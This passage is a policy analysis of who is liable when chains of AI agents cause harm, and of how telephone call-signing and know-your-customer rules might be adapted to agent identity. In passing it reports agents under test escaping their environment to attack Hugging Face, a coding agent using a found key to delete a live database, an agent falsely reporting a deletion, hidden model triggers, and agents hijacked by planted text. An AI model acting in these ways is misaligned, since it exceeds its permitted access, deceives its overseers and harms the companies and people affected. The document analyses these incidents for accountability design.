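The EU's AI Act and Singapore's framework for agents give different duties to different companies in the supply chain. The AI Act distinguishes the "provider", which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses it. According to Hennis, the deployer of a high-risk system must, among other duties, follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The same article requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its components and tools on the information and technical access it needs from them.

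That agreement is the closest thing in the Act to a rule for chains, but it would not help the man. It is required only for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as scoring people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, and debt collection is not one of them. EU legislators have also postponed the duties for the listed uses until December 2027. And Article 25 is written for companies that know their suppliers when they build a system, whereas B's agent may have found C that morning.

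Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that an organisation limit what an agent can do before deploying it, decide which steps need a person's approval, and agree with model developers, system builders and tool suppliers on who is responsible for what, ideally by contract. The deploying organisation remains accountable for what its agents do. This is good advice for A when it signs up B as a regular partner, but it is less helpful for dealing with an agent that B brings in without telling A.

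### Compensation without proof of fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, software counts as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. A person harmed by a defective product need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes liable as a manufacturer.

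If two companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive also lets the victim claim all of it from either. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help a victim who faces three companies and cannot see any of their records.

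But the Directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that the victim does not use for work. The man's $400 loss is purely financial, so he could not recover it under the Directive. He might recover for a psychological illness caused by the threats, if he could show that a defect in one of the agents led to them.

### Three deployers in one chain

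Most of these rules identify a deployer, but the debt case has three. The CMA compares agents to employees. An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs at work, but usually not for those of an independent contractor, unless it chose or supervised the contractor carelessly or had a duty it could not delegate. If A's agent is like an employee of A, then B looks like a contractor and C like a contractor's contractor, so each company would be liable for its own agent and little else.

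On that view, C is the easiest to sue. In the United States, a federal statute forbids debt collectors to harass anyone while collecting a debt, and C would have trouble denying that its agent sent the messages. Suing C works if the man can find it and it has money. If C is a shell company abroad, he needs a claim against A or B, which may be solvent but less directly involved in the harm.

One possible claim relies on agency law, which covers one party (the "agent", in a legal sense unrelated to AI) acting for another. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which cites a discrimination case against Workday, a company that sells AI tools for screening job applicants. A US court let claims against Workday proceed on the theory that its tool acted as the agent of the employers that used it, so the vendor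 could be directly liable along with the employers. The man could similarly argue that B and C acted on A's behalf, but A would reply that it asked only for a name and never authorised threats. The Workday ruling also only allowed the case to continue, and the employers there had hired Workday themselves, whereas A never hired C.

Contracts do not settle who is liable. A and B may agree that B will cover A's losses, but Frankfurt Kurnit notes that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. A and C have no contract with each other. The firm expects chains of agents from different vendors to be the next difficult area, though it says such cases are still emerging.

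European data protection law goes furthest towards treating a chain as a whole. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and B matched a debt to the wrong man. Where several companies take part in the same processing of someone's data and each bears some responsibility for the damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. That company can then claim the others' shares. Damages can cover distress as well as financial loss. A company is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. The main uncertainty is whether A's search request, B's match and C's messages are "the same processing" or three separate operations. The rule would not help a business that lost money if the chain misused nobody's personal data.

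The main advantage of joint and several liability over an approach that starts with the nearest deployer is that the victim doesn't have to work out who did what. But it is harsh on a company with a small share of the blame if its partners have gone bankrupt. Some payment systems avoid arguments over blame by dividing losses according to a formula.

Liability law helps even less when harm has no wrongdoer. Each of the forty collectors may have acted lawfully and with reasonable care, and a judge hearing one claim against one company would not see the pattern. The DRCF paper suggests new monitoring and detection tools for such harm.

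### Developers and the Hugging Face breach

The liability of the companies that make the underlying models is the most contested. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports, citing an FTC official, that the agents probed the site for weaknesses before carrying out a large-scale attack. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet but failed to do so.

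Part of the disagreement is about whether anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, treats the attack as one no human ordered and concludes that nobody can yet say who is liable. Ferguson suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable if the tests end in real hacks. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a tester may have told an agent to break into a practice target without telling it to attack Hugging Face. Under Ferguson's suggestion, the general instruction is enough for liability. That seems right for compensation claims, because a company that runs a hacking agent should expect it to look for ways around obstacles, and the company controls how the test is contained.

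Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor. Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators, but argued that criminal law on hacking is poorly suited to them. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI can say that it never intended its agents to reach Hugging Face. In March 2026 a federal court applied the same statute to a much milder case, issuing a preliminary injunction against a Perplexity shopping agent that logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. Perplexity has appealed. If both readings hold, a company could violate the statute when its agent does what users ask, but not when its agent attacks a stranger's computers without the company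 intending it.

Ferguson's record shows how much liability depends on who runs the agent. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC should not penalise a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool, and under Ferguson's leadership the FTC cancelled the order in 2025. That position is consistent with the later remarks about hacking tests. Rytr supplied a tool to customers, and the FTC had not shown that it caused substantial injury, whereas OpenAI ran its agents itself and they did damage. Because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, the Hugging Face breach is an easier case than a chain in which B rents a model from one company and its agent software from another.

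An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, is closer to that harder case. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem in April 2026. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at its cloud provider. A lawyer could make a reasonable case against any of the four companies involved, because PocketOS left the key where the agent could find it, Cursor built the agent, Anthropic trained the model whose output led the agent to use the key, and the cloud provider's system accepted the command.

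Regulators have started to investigate. At the end of September, the FTC announced that it would demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group the two companies had used to investigate incidents. The UK's data protection regulator has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. Its technology director said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*), but the regulator has found nobody in breach and acknowledges that some questions are at the edge of existing law. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still identified essential gaps in liability, above all for model developers.

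The case for holding developers liable is strongest where a fault lies in the model and no deployer could reasonably find it. The hidden triggers that Reid and colleagues describe are an example, since only the developer controls the training. The new EU Directive would already make the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, within the Directive's limits on damage. The case is much weaker for the date-of-birth error. The developer of B's model never saw the request, and B could have prevented the error by requiring its agent to check one more field.

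## Establishing who is on the other end

If A's customer invented the debt, the man's strongest claim may be against that customer, whom neither he nor C can identify. Terminating telephone providers had the same problem for decades. Fraudsters exploited it by displaying the numbers of banks and tax offices, a practice called spoofing.

The American remedy is a system of digital signatures called STIR/SHAKEN. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, produced the signing protocols (STIR). ATIS, a telecom industry body, and the SIP Forum then specified how carriers should use them (SHAKEN). In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the FCC to make carriers adopt the system on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The Act allowed extensions for some providers that would otherwise face undue hardship (FCC, 2026).

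### What happens to a signed call

A digital signature is a code that a company computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) gives the fullest recent official account of how carriers use these signatures, and proposes repairs to the system. When a customer dials, the originating provider assesses how much it knows about the customer and the number. It then builds a small token, called a PASSporT, that contains the calling number, the called number, the time, a grade for how much the provider knows, and an identifier that only the provider can match to its records. The provider signs the token and puts it in the call's set-up message, along with the web address of its certificate. A certificate is a file in which an approved authority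 confirms which company a public key belongs to. Intermediate providers should normally pass the token on unchanged.

The grade is the attestation, and it has three levels:

- **A (full):** the provider put the call onto the network, has identified its customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B (partial):** the provider put the call onto the network and has identified its customer, but has not verified the right to the number.
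- **C (gateway):** the provider has no relationship with the caller, as when a gateway provider receives a call from abroad.

The terminating provider fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key to check the signature. To stop a fraudster from copying a valid token onto another call, it also compares the numbers in the token with those in the set-up message and checks that the token is recent, normally no more than a minute old. If everything matches, the terminating provider knows which company signed the token and that nobody has changed the numbers since, but it still has to trust the signer about the attestation level.

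A valid signature does not oblige anyone to deliver the call. Terminating providers feed the attestation into analytics software, which helps them decide which calls to block or label as spam.

### Who may sign

A carrier cannot issue its own certificate. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which the industry runs and pays for, sets the admission policy. A contractor called iconectiv applies the policy and gives each accepted carrier a credential called a service provider code token. The carrier presents this token to one of the certification authorities (there were 11 in April 2026) to get its certificates. These expire, so the carrier has to keep presenting the token to get new ones.

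Admission mostly requires paperwork. An applicant needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, an industry company code, and an entry in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers describe what they do to stop illegal calls. The FCC says that none of these requirements tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business. The annual fee for 2026 ranges from $450 to $97,500.

More than 1,900 providers could sign calls by the end of 2025, and over 550 of them had joined that year. Many of the new ones were probably responding to an FCC (2025) rule that took effect on 18 September. A provider may still hire another company to sign its calls, but that company must now use the provider's certificate. Previously, the signature on a call might identify only the hired company.

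The STI-GA can revoke a provider's credential for breaking its agreement, which includes the rules on attestation, but in practice it revokes credentials for other reasons. In 2025, according to the STI-GA, 99 participants lost their credentials for not paying their fees and 99 for not supplying revenue data. Sixty of these later got them back. Seven more providers lost theirs after the FCC deleted their database entries. The STI-GA has told FCC staff that it has never permanently revoked a credential on its own initiative except over fees or revenue data. It did pursue some providers over false attestations, but they fixed the problem before revocation or won reinstatement. As far as the FCC knows, no certification authority has been suspended or removed.

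The STI-GA has some reason for caution, because wrongly revoking a credential could damage an honest company's business. When the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 database entries in December 2024, only 52 were possible matches for authorised signers, and several of those had another valid entry or quickly filed a new one. Even so, a system that expels companies over an unpaid $450 fee but not for vouching falsely gives them little reason to vouch carefully.

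### Calls that arrive without a signature

The best-known figures on call signing come from TNS, which sells call analytics to carriers. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, reports in its summary *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers. The large carriers had already reached 85% in 2023, according to GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024), so their progress has stalled. For the first half of 2026, TNS (2026) reports about 85% for the top seven carriers and around 20% for the others.

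TransNexus, which sells signing and robocall-prevention software, measures the share of calls that reach its customers with a signature. That share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, then recovered to 44.4% in December (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*) and 54.8% in August 2026, the highest the company has recorded (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026). Both vendors profit from carriers' worries about robocalls, and neither has a random sample of US calls. But both sets of data show that a large share of calls still arrive unsigned, five years after the deadline.

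The main technical cause is old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN puts its token in the set-up message of an internet-based call, and older telephone networks have no place for it. A single old link strips the token, even if the companies at both ends have modern networks. Smaller carriers have been slow to replace this equipment because of the cost.

Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus suspects that certain providers route calls over old links to hide that they signed them. This is plausible, but ordinary software that picks the cheapest route would leave much the same pattern, and the published figures cannot separate the two.

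The FCC has to report to Congress on the system every three years. In its second report, in 2025, it credited signatures with deterring spoofing, helping investigators trace calls and improving call analytics, but acknowledged that false attestations undermine these benefits. Among those who filed comments for the report, eight blamed non-internet links and five raised false A-level attestations, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. The trade groups INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2025) asked the FCC to look beyond technical authentication and assess the system's real-world impact. That is a fair request, because the share of signed calls measures adoption and is a poor guide to how many people still get scam calls.

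### Signers who vouch falsely

Tracebacks are investigations that follow a suspicious call to its source. ZipDX, a company that has pressed the FCC for stricter rules, reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of them. Many suspicious calls therefore come from companies inside the system.

TransUnion, which sells caller-identification services, told the FCC that 89.4% of calls from the ten most prolific robocall signers in a TransNexus ranking carried an A. The figure covers all calls from those ten companies, including legitimate ones, and it varies from month to month. TransNexus's own figure for the top ten was 88.1% in December 2025 and 71% in August 2026. The companies in the top ten can change, so the drop does not show that any one of them became more honest.

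Other counts cover only illegal or spoofed calls. The American Bankers Association, whose members are among the victims of spoofing, helped analyse 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B. TNS found an A on 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026. Numeracle, another vendor, put the share of illegal calls with an A at 48%. The samples and definitions differ too much to average the figures, but even the lowest is high for a level that is supposed to rule out spoofing.

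An A is still worth something. In the TransNexus data for August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-level calls, 3.8% of B-level calls and 7.8% of C-level calls. A call with an A was about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a call with a C. But there were four times as many A-level calls as C-level calls, so A-level calls accounted for roughly two-fifths of the robocalls that carried any level. A terminating provider that accepted every A-level call without further checks would let through a lot of abuse.

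False attestations have several causes. Originating providers earn money from traffic, so a strict check can lose them a customer. They may also lack the information they need, because a business can get its numbers from one company and place its calls through another, and a reseller may stand between the originating provider and the actual caller. Under the ATIS standard, each provider decides what counts as a legitimate right to a number.

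Lingo Telecom took advantage of that latitude. In January 2024 it gave an A-level attestation to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that it had a right to the numbers it used. TNS data for the first half of 2025 suggest that carelessness is common elsewhere, since nobody can have a verified right to an invalid number. Some top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and other carriers gave one to 57%. TNS reports roughly 1.6% for the first half of 2026, which would be a great improvement if it counted the same way in both periods.

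### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

To improve coverage, the FCC proposed to ban carriers from choosing an old link when an internet route is available. Carriers would also have to block unsigned calls that reach them over an internet link. The exceptions would be calls to emergency services and the like, and calls that a gateway provider receives from abroad. Every intermediate provider that receives an unsigned call from an old network would have to sign it before sending it over an internet link. Only the first intermediate provider has to do this now. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* describes an earlier proposal that would give the owners of old networks two years to upgrade or adopt another method of authentication.

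These measures would probably raise the share of signed calls faster than the quality of the information. An intermediate provider that signs a stranger's call can honestly give it only a C, which helps an investigator see where the call entered the modern network, but not who placed it. The FCC also asked whether dishonest providers would respond by giving up their internet links, leaving only the old route.

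To address false attestation, the FCC proposed to write the three attestation levels into its own rules and to specify what proves a right to use a number. The signer could show that it assigned the number itself, or a customer that is a reseller could present a "delegate certificate" from the company that assigned it. A general promise like the one Lingo accepted would no longer be enough. The rules would also forbid providers to sell levels or wilfully misstate them in either direction, since a provider may pick a low level to attract less scrutiny. The STI-GA would have to vet applicants properly, gather evidence from traceback investigators and analytics companies, and report its enforcement to the FCC every quarter.

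The FCC proposes that resellers choose the attestation level for their customers' calls and that the originating provider sign with that level. Resellers are closest to the callers, so they have the information to make this choice. But, as the FCC recognises, the originating provider could be obliged to sign an A-level attestation that it has no way to check.

The proposals went out for public comment, and carriers do not have to follow them unless the FCC adopts them. The stricter definitions would help honest companies immediately. Dishonest companies have been ignoring the existing definitions, so the effect on them depends mainly on whether the STI-GA starts expelling signers for lying.

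### Signatures that agents already have

A2A lets a company sign its agent card. The signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. A's agent can therefore detect a forged copy of B's card if it already has reason to trust B's key. Signing is optional, and the protocol has no counterpart to the STI-GA to decide whose keys deserve trust. A signed card also works in the opposite direction from caller authentication, since A learns about B from it but B learns nothing about A or A's customer.

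Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, identifies the sender. A company publishes a public key at a standard address on its website, and its software signs each web request. The signature covers the name of the site being visited and expires after a set time, so a thief cannot reuse it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. A website receiving such a request can confirm that it came from OpenAI's agent, but not which of OpenAI's customers is behind it or what the customer approved. Like the signatures on email, Web Bot Auth ties a message to a domain, and anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars.

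The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in 2026 and has started a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two of its staff, describes bad habits in early deployments. People share their passwords with agents, so nobody can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who steals them. NIST mainly recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. This is practical inside one company, but NIST concedes that it is harder for consumers' agents, where the business on the other end may struggle even to tell an agent from a human.

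Several technical standards carry authority from one program to the next. OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, has a token format that can list each party that acted for another. Under the standard, though, the receiver must ignore all but the current actor when deciding what to permit. The IETF's Transaction Tokens draft carries the original user and the context of the request along a chain of services. It is designed for use within one trusted domain, such as A's own servers, and does not by itself cover a chain that runs from A to B to C. Another draft lets a company's login system vouch for an employee to an outside application, as long as the application trusts that login system.

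Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, argues that OAuth identifies the software an agent runs in, not the agent that makes the decisions. Sharif's draft would have every running copy of an agent sign each operation separately and carry a signed "passport" with one of five trust levels, from unsigned to fully audited. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif works for a security company, and the document is an IETF draft, which anyone can submit and which has no official standing. Telephone attestation grades what a carrier knows about its customer. The passport's trust levels instead grade how thoroughly an issuer has checked an agent, so a dishonest customer could still do plenty of harm with a fully audited one.

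### Levels A, B and C for an agent's task

None of these schemes lets C see how much A knows about the person behind a task. A could add that information by signing an attestation modelled on the telephone levels. Authority for this particular task would take the place of the right to use a number.

| Level | What a telephone provider vouches for | What an agent provider would vouch for | Example from the debt case |
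|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the right to the number | It knows the principal and has proof that the principal approved this task | A has identified its customer and holds a signed approval to find a named debtor |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number | It knows the principal but relies on a general permission | A has identified its customer, who said only "get my money back" |
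| C | It does not know the caller | It does not know the principal and vouches only for which provider sent the task | B confirms to C that the task came from A |

Experience with telephone networks suggests that a level A attestation should come with evidence wherever possible. A customer could approve the task with a key held on their own phone and not by agent A. Agent A could then attach the signed approval for agent B to check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, works roughly this way. Shoppers sign "mandates" that approve a purchase or set limits on it. But people who have to approve every step soon approve whatever they are asked to, which NIST calls consent fatigue. It would therefore make sense to require level A only for steps such as spending money, releasing personal data or contacting a stranger, and to accept level B for steps such as checking the weather.

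A's signed statement would have to list the permitted action, its target, any limits, an expiry time, and whether the receiver may hand the task on. Instead of naming the customer, it could include a random identifier, like the one in a telephone token, that would let A find the account later without revealing the account to everyone in the chain.

The telephone design needs one large change. A carrier can sign the called number because it knows the destination from the start, but A cannot name C because B's agent has not chosen C yet. A would instead address its statement to B, and B would attach it, unaltered, to a new statement addressed to C. In that new statement, B could give the customer's identity a C rating at most, since B has never dealt with the customer, but it could still vouch for what it added to the request.

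C's system would then compare the action B requested with the action A's statement permits. In the debt case, A asked B only to find the man, so sending him messages would fall outside the permission however B worded the request. C's agent could pause and ask for authorisation before contacting him. This check works only if both companies use the same fixed terms for actions, such as "find a person" and "send a message". AGNTCY's review found that A2A messages have no field for the operation, so companies would have to agree on an extension.

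B could also leave out A's statement, as an old telephone link does. The rules should specify from the start what C does with a task that arrives without one. Blocking all such tasks would be safe but harsh on small companies that have not yet adopted the system. A reasonable compromise is to refuse risky actions and allow the rest. Low levels can also hurt innocent people. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get the lowest level through no fault of their own and be blocked.

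Someone also has to catch false attestations. The STI-GA has relied largely on formal complaints, with poor results. An agent scheme could instead require each signer to produce the evidence behind a random sample of its level-A tasks every month. A signer that could not do so would lose the right to sign at level A. This would cost much less than checking every task, and it would not depend on a victim working out whom to complain about.

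### What a valid signature cannot prove

In Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, a signature would have exposed the stranger who copied the display name of Ash's owner, but many of the other failures would have happened even with valid signatures.

If A's customer invented the debt, A can still honestly attest at level A, because it knows the customer and the customer did approve the task. Telephone fraudsters exploit the same weakness with SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards and place calls as if they were ordinary subscribers. The GSMA summary describes how the carrier attests to such calls at level A, since the number does belong to the SIM card, even though the call is a scam.

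Signatures also cannot show that an agent is working for the company that signs. If an attacker takes control of B's agent through planted text, the agent still has access to B's key, and its requests to C will pass every check. This is a bigger problem than in telephony, where the equipment that signs calls does not take instructions from what callers say. B can reduce the risk by keeping the key in a separate program that signs only requests within A's permission, though this would not stop an attacker who stayed within that permission.

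A signature also protects a mistake, such as the missing date of birth, as faithfully as the rest of the request.

Reports of finished work have a similar weakness. Sharif distinguishes attestation, which is a claim, from evidence that others can check, such as a signed record of the exact request and response. That distinction is useful, but the record covers only what the systems sent each other, so Ash's report about the deleted email would still have been false if it had been signed.

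Above all, the signature's reliability depends on the identity check A made when the customer opened the account. If the customer used a stolen identity document and A did not notice, every statement A signs about that customer leads investigators to the wrong person.

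## Vetting customers and neighbouring providers

US rules require telephone companies to know who their customers are. They also require every carrier to vet the carriers that send it calls, and to refuse calls from any carrier that has not registered with the FCC. The results have disappointed the FCC, mainly because it let carriers decide how much checking was enough.

### Three duties under current US rules

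The first duty, "know your customer", falls on the originating provider. It must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who they are. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) explains that carriers may choose their own methods, as long as these make illegal calling harder. The FCC has advised extra caution with customers who want to place calls in bulk, but it has not defined "bulk".

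The second duty, "know your upstream provider", requires every carrier to take reasonable and effective steps to ensure that the companies sending it calls directly do not use it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. If a call passes through three carriers, the third must vet only the second, and relies on the second to meet its own duty to vet the first.

The third duty relies on a public register, the Robocall Mitigation Database. A carrier may accept calls directly only from companies with an entry in it, so a company that loses its entry loses its route into the network. The database opened in April 2021 for originating and terminating providers, and the FCC later extended it to all providers in between, including resellers with no equipment. The FCC counted 10,872 filings on 21 April 2026. By July there were more than 11,000, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of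 the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

In each filing, the company identifies itself, states how far it has adopted call signing, and includes a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. It must also promise to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. But a filing consists mostly of the company's own claims. The FCC is investigating whether some people create dummy filings that a dishonest carrier can use to start sending calls quickly.

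### Gateway providers and foreign calls

American regulators have little power over foreign carriers, so the rules rely on the gateway provider. It must file its own plan in the database and vet the foreign companies that send it calls. If a foreign call displays a US number, the gateway provider may accept it only from a foreign carrier listed in the database, and must sign the call if it arrives unsigned. When the FCC notifies it of suspected illegal calls, it must investigate, and must block the calls unless it finds they are legal.

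The FCC first applied several of these duties to gateway providers. In 2023 it extended some of them, including the 24-hour deadline for answering traceback requests, to other domestic carriers.

Foreign callers may be out of the authorities' reach, but they need a gateway provider to get to American phones, so the authorities have a domestic company to pursue. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), filed on behalf of low-income clients, list several state lawsuits against internet telephone companies. In one, Vermont accused the gateway provider TCA VoIP of knowingly bringing hundreds of millions of illegal calls into the country.

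### Why flexible duties disappointed

A carrier loses revenue each time it turns away a customer or neighbouring provider. The vendor Numeracle told the FCC that this is a basic conflict of interest for originating providers. The FCC accepts much of this argument. It believes the prospect of revenue deters some carriers from even the most basic checks on the companies that send them traffic, and that others don't take the duty seriously.

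A small number of carriers seem to account for most illegal calls. ZipDX analysed a set of these calls and found that 25 carriers, about one in 430 of the companies in the database, accounted for 80% of them, and 45 carriers accounted for 90%. The figures depend on which calls ZipDX collected, and a list of names can go out of date quickly when owners close one company and open another. Even so, if the true concentration is close to this, carriers could stop a large share of the abuse by refusing to deal with a few dozen companies.

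SK Teleco, an internet telephone company with an address in Montana, shows how long carriers can fail to do that. In early 2025, people across the United States received a recorded message from "Mary" or "Kimberly", claiming to be from Walmart, about a $919.45 order for a PlayStation 5. Those who pressed 1 to cancel reached an operator who tried to get personal details, including social security numbers, and sometimes pretended to work for a federal agency. The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2025) cites an estimate by YouMail, a voicemail app company, of nearly 8 million such calls between January and April. SK Teleco had signed more than 97% of the calls in this campaign that YouMail identified between May 2024 and March 2025.

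The signatures therefore worked as intended, since they showed which company was vouching for the calls. Investigators also traced calls to SK Teleco and notified it. The company did not dispute originating 13 of them, which it attributed to two customers, and did not respond to requests about 16 more. At the end of March 2025, another company, Mexico IP Phone, began to carry the same recordings. It shared a registered agent, switching infrastructure, website provider and email provider with SK Teleco. The FCC concluded that the two were apparently closely affiliated and that SK Teleco was trying to avoid detection.

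The FCC sent its formal notice in December 2025. SK Teleco replied that it had cut off the customers responsible and that the 16 requests had gone to a spam folder, but still did not answer them. In June 2026, almost 17 months after the first traced call, the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) removed the company from the database and required neighbouring providers to stop taking its calls. The order is based on SK Teleco's inadequate replies to the FCC, so an equally dishonest company that gave adequate replies might have stayed in the database longer.

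The carriers downstream of SK Teleco had enough information to drop it before the order, but little reason to give up a paying customer. The National Consumer Law Center complained, in a filing that the FCC quotes, that these carriers learned of SK Teleco's role from repeated tracebacks and went on carrying its calls. The Center advocates stricter rules, but its account is plausible because a traceback reaches the originating provider through the carrier that took the call from it.

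### What the FCC proposed in 2026

In May 2026, the FCC proposed to replace the flexible duty towards neighbouring providers with five categories of checks. A carrier would have to complete them before signing or renewing a contract with an upstream provider, and repeat them whenever it received evidence of a problem.

The carrier would collect the neighbour's legal and former names, a real business address, bank details, the identities of its leaders and of anyone who owns at least 10% of the company, and any investigations in the past five years. It would also ask whether another carrier had ever refused to serve the neighbour.

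To check compliance, a provider would read the neighbour's filing in the database, confirm that the neighbour had a credential for signing calls, and look for licence revocations and other enforcement action.

To verify a company, someone would have to speak to an owner or manager, check that the office exists, and compare the company's details with those of current and former neighbouring providers. This comparison is the check most likely to have linked Mexico IP Phone to SK Teleco. The FCC also lists poor spelling on a company's website as a warning sign, but this is out of date now that a language model can write a website without spelling mistakes in minutes.

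*Monitoring.* The carrier would use call analytics to look for suspicious patterns and to check whether the neighbour's traffic fits the business it described.

A provider would refuse or end service to a neighbouring provider if the evidence gave an objectively reasonable basis for thinking the neighbour was likely to send illegal calls.

Carriers' general duty to take effective measures would also cover all illegal calls from upstream, not just a high volume of them. The FCC asked whether 30 days was a suitable limit for dealing with new evidence, while ZipDX suggested cutting off a neighbour that had not resolved a problem within 72 hours.

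The customer rules, which the FCC proposed in April, are less settled. The FCC asked for comments on requiring a name, physical address, government identification number and second telephone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to state how they planned to use the service and give the internet address they would call from. Some of these proposals resemble the conditions Lingo accepted in 2024 after signing the imitation Biden calls, such as collecting proof of a customer's legal name, address and line of business.

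The FCC was more definite about fines, proposing a base fine of $2,500 per call when an originating provider breaks the customer rule. That would come to $32,500 for the 13 calls SK Teleco did not dispute and nearly $20 billion for the whole Walmart campaign in early 2025. The actual penalty would depend on how many calls investigators could document and how much money the company had left. The alternative the FCC described, a fine per customer, would have counted only two violations.

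Neither set of proposals appears to have become binding by early December 2026. Replies to comments on the customer rules were due by 27 July, according to Mondaq's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). Despite its title, TransNexus' *FCC Know-Your-Upstream-Provider and SHAKEN rules adopted* (2026) describes proposed rules. The vote reported on 19 November in *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) was instead about banning several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that internet telephone companies will need new national security certifications to get numbers directly.

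The FCC has also proposed stricter filing rules for the database. In September it asked for comments on a public scorecard that would rate carriers on how well they protect people from illegal calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*). A scorecard might help with the incentive problem, because a carrier with a bad rating could lose customers, but it would put much less pressure on a wholesale carrier that the public has never heard of.

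### Objections about privacy, cost and small firms

The sharpest objections are to collecting identification from everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center support action against robocalls, but in a coalition letter, *FNPRM on Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), they urge the FCC not to require identity documents from all subscribers. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the proposal would end anonymous calling and cut off people without current identification, who are more likely to be poor, disabled, Black or Hispanic. It also predicts that the rule would not reduce unwanted calls.

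The National Consumer Law Center wants tougher rules but shares some of these concerns. A homeless person may have no address to give, and someone who has fled a violent partner may need a phone that the partner cannot trace. The Center proposes matching the checks to the type of service. Internet telephone companies would always have to identify their customers, because their services make it cheap to place thousands of calls at once under false numbers. Their customers already have a broadband connection, so those who need anonymity can use an app such as Signal. Mobile companies would have to identify anyone buying prepaid lines in bulk and customers who pay by monthly bill, most of whom already go through a credit check. A person buying one prepaid phone in a shop could remain anonymous.

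This is a better design than a universal rule, since it puts the burden on services that can do the most damage. It also partly answers EFF's prediction. Some fraudsters would use stolen documents, but that costs money, adds to their legal risk, and means they can lose service when the carrier finds out. The National Consumer Law Center would also have carriers ask customers what calls they expect to make and investigate when the traffic looks different. This could catch customers who used forged documents, such as a supposed dental practice that makes 50,000 calls in a day.

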